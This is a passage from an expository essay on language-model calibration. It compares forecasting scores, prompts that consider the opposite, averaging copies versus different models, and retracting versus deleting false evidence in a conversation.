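In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini scored between 0.161 and 0.183 on 568 questions, while a community of human forecasters scored 0.084. When the models gave a probability of about 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. The paper calls this overconfidence, but the models overestimated how likely events were, as the doctors did with pneumonia, rather than being too sure of their forecasts.

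By summer 2026, newer systems had nearly caught up with professional forecasters, but a good score doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures calibration separately because a forecaster who is very good at separating likely events from unlikely ones can score well and still be overconfident. Testing whether a model revises its forecasts too much or too little requires a series of forecasts on each question rather than one.

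### Considering the opposite

People become better calibrated when they write down reasons against their answer, because they have usually thought only of reasons for it. A model will normally list these reasons, whereas a stubborn expert may not make a serious effort. But a model can write a fluent case for almost anything and then give that case too much weight, as Gemma did with opposing advice.

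One method in the trivia comparison, listing several possible answers with a probability for each, is much like asking neuropsychologists to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. It cut Llama's calibration error from 35 points to 16. It also made right answers somewhat easier to tell from wrong ones, so it did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 60% instead of 63%.

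Asking a model to discuss its own uncertainty did less. When Damani and colleagues gave this instruction to the Qwen model they had rewarded only for right answers, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. The instruction helped more with the model trained on their new reward for honest confidence, whose error was 9 points without the discussion and 3 with it.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested prompts on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and found that the prompts modestly improved calibration but made discrimination worse. One prompt told models to start from 50%, the true share of correct claims. Looking for reasons against a particular answer is different because it should reduce confidence more when the answer is wrong.

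An opposite-answer prompt probably works best on a model like GPT-4o before anyone objects, because the model is too sure before an objection and too unsure after one.

### Asking several models

Averaging several people's estimates helps when their errors differ. Copies of one model share the same training, so their answers differ mainly because of randomness in word choice. Averaging their answers therefore removes some random error but leaves the errors learned in training.

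Suppose five copies of a language model each answer 100 two-answer questions and get 70% right. All five know the answers to the same 55 questions and are wrong about the same 20. On the remaining 25, each copy has an independent 60% chance of being right.

| | Five independent judges | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 84% | 72% |
| Accuracy when all five agree | 99% | 74% |

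When five copies of a language model agree, their answer is barely more reliable than one copy's. A user who treats them as five independent judges, who would almost certainly be right if they agreed, will become far too confident.

Confidence can still improve a vote among copies of a model. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than counting every answer equally. Averaging a model's repeated confidence estimates for the same answer helped only a little, because the estimates were already similar.

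Combining different models works better than combining copies of one model, but different models aren't independent either. All three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* overestimated how often events would happen, and averaging can't correct an error they share. The study's main measure, the correlation between the models' errors, can make models look more alike than they are. If three forecasters independently say 50%, they all miss by the same amount whatever happens, even if they reasoned differently.

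A more practical test is how much pooling improves the forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared several combinations on 4,974 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Pool of models | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast, adjusted for past errors | 0.0757 |
| Outside forecast combined with models | 0.0732 |

Pooling the models improved on the best one by about 8%. The outside forecast was better still, and adding the models to it improved it by another 3%. The models' forecasts evidently contained information that the outside forecast lacked, but adding more models was no substitute for the outside forecast.

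### Retraction or deletion?

People often keep part of a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, and a judge cannot make jurors forget what they have heard. With a language model, a user can delete the false statement and run the conversation again without it.

Retraction leaves the statement in the conversation and adds a correction, so both can still affect the next reply. Deletion removes the statement's influence only if the user also deletes everything the model wrote because of it. Suppose a user shows a model the case studies of the two invented firefighters, and it explains why people who like risk do better at the job. If she then deletes the case studies but keeps the explanation, the model is in much the same position as the students after their debriefing. She needs to go back to before the cases appeared and clear any notes or saved memories that mention them.

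Kumaran and colleagues removed Gemma's bias towards its first answer by hiding that answer, but also by attributing it to another model. This is indirect evidence that deletion may not always be necessary. It doesn't show how well an explicit retraction works, because they never told Gemma that the answer was discredited.

Researchers could compare retracting evidence with deleting it by repeating the firefighter experiment on a model. One copy would get the cases, another would get them followed by a retraction, a third would get them and then have them deleted, and a fourth would never get them. The fourth is essential because models that overreact to criticism might also overreact to a retraction and end up doubting a well-supported claim.

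Deletion also has a drawback, because it removes the warning along with the false claim. If the model can search the web, it may find the claim again and believe it. In that case a retraction is more useful, preferably in a new conversation that identifies the claim as false and leaves out the arguments for it.

The table compares the six remedies, with grading for abstention counted under feedback.

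| Remedy | Condition for success | Does it hold for a model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that rewards honest confidence | Prompt, clear results | Yes, where a computer can check answers | Strong on small models, weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Two large 2026 models did badly without it |
| Recording confidence before a challenge | Nobody has yet influenced the answer | Yes, except for influences from training | Good on older models, especially when users repeat the question |
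| Updating step by step | Evidence arrives gradually and its strength is clear | Yes in simple tasks, less clearly in arguments | Large gains on older models. Recent systems forecast well, but that doesn't show how they revise |
| Considering the opposite | The person has overlooked reasons against her answer | Partly, but a model may overreact to its own arguments | Indirect. Listing alternatives helped an older model, and other prompts had mixed effects in a 2026 study |
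| Averaging several judges | Their errors differ | Only partly for different models, and hardly at all for copies | Moderate gains from pooling models in a 2026 study, with better results from adding an outside forecast |
| Removing discredited information | The falsehood and what followed from it no longer have influence | Yes, if the user deletes both | Indirect, from hiding an older model's own answers |
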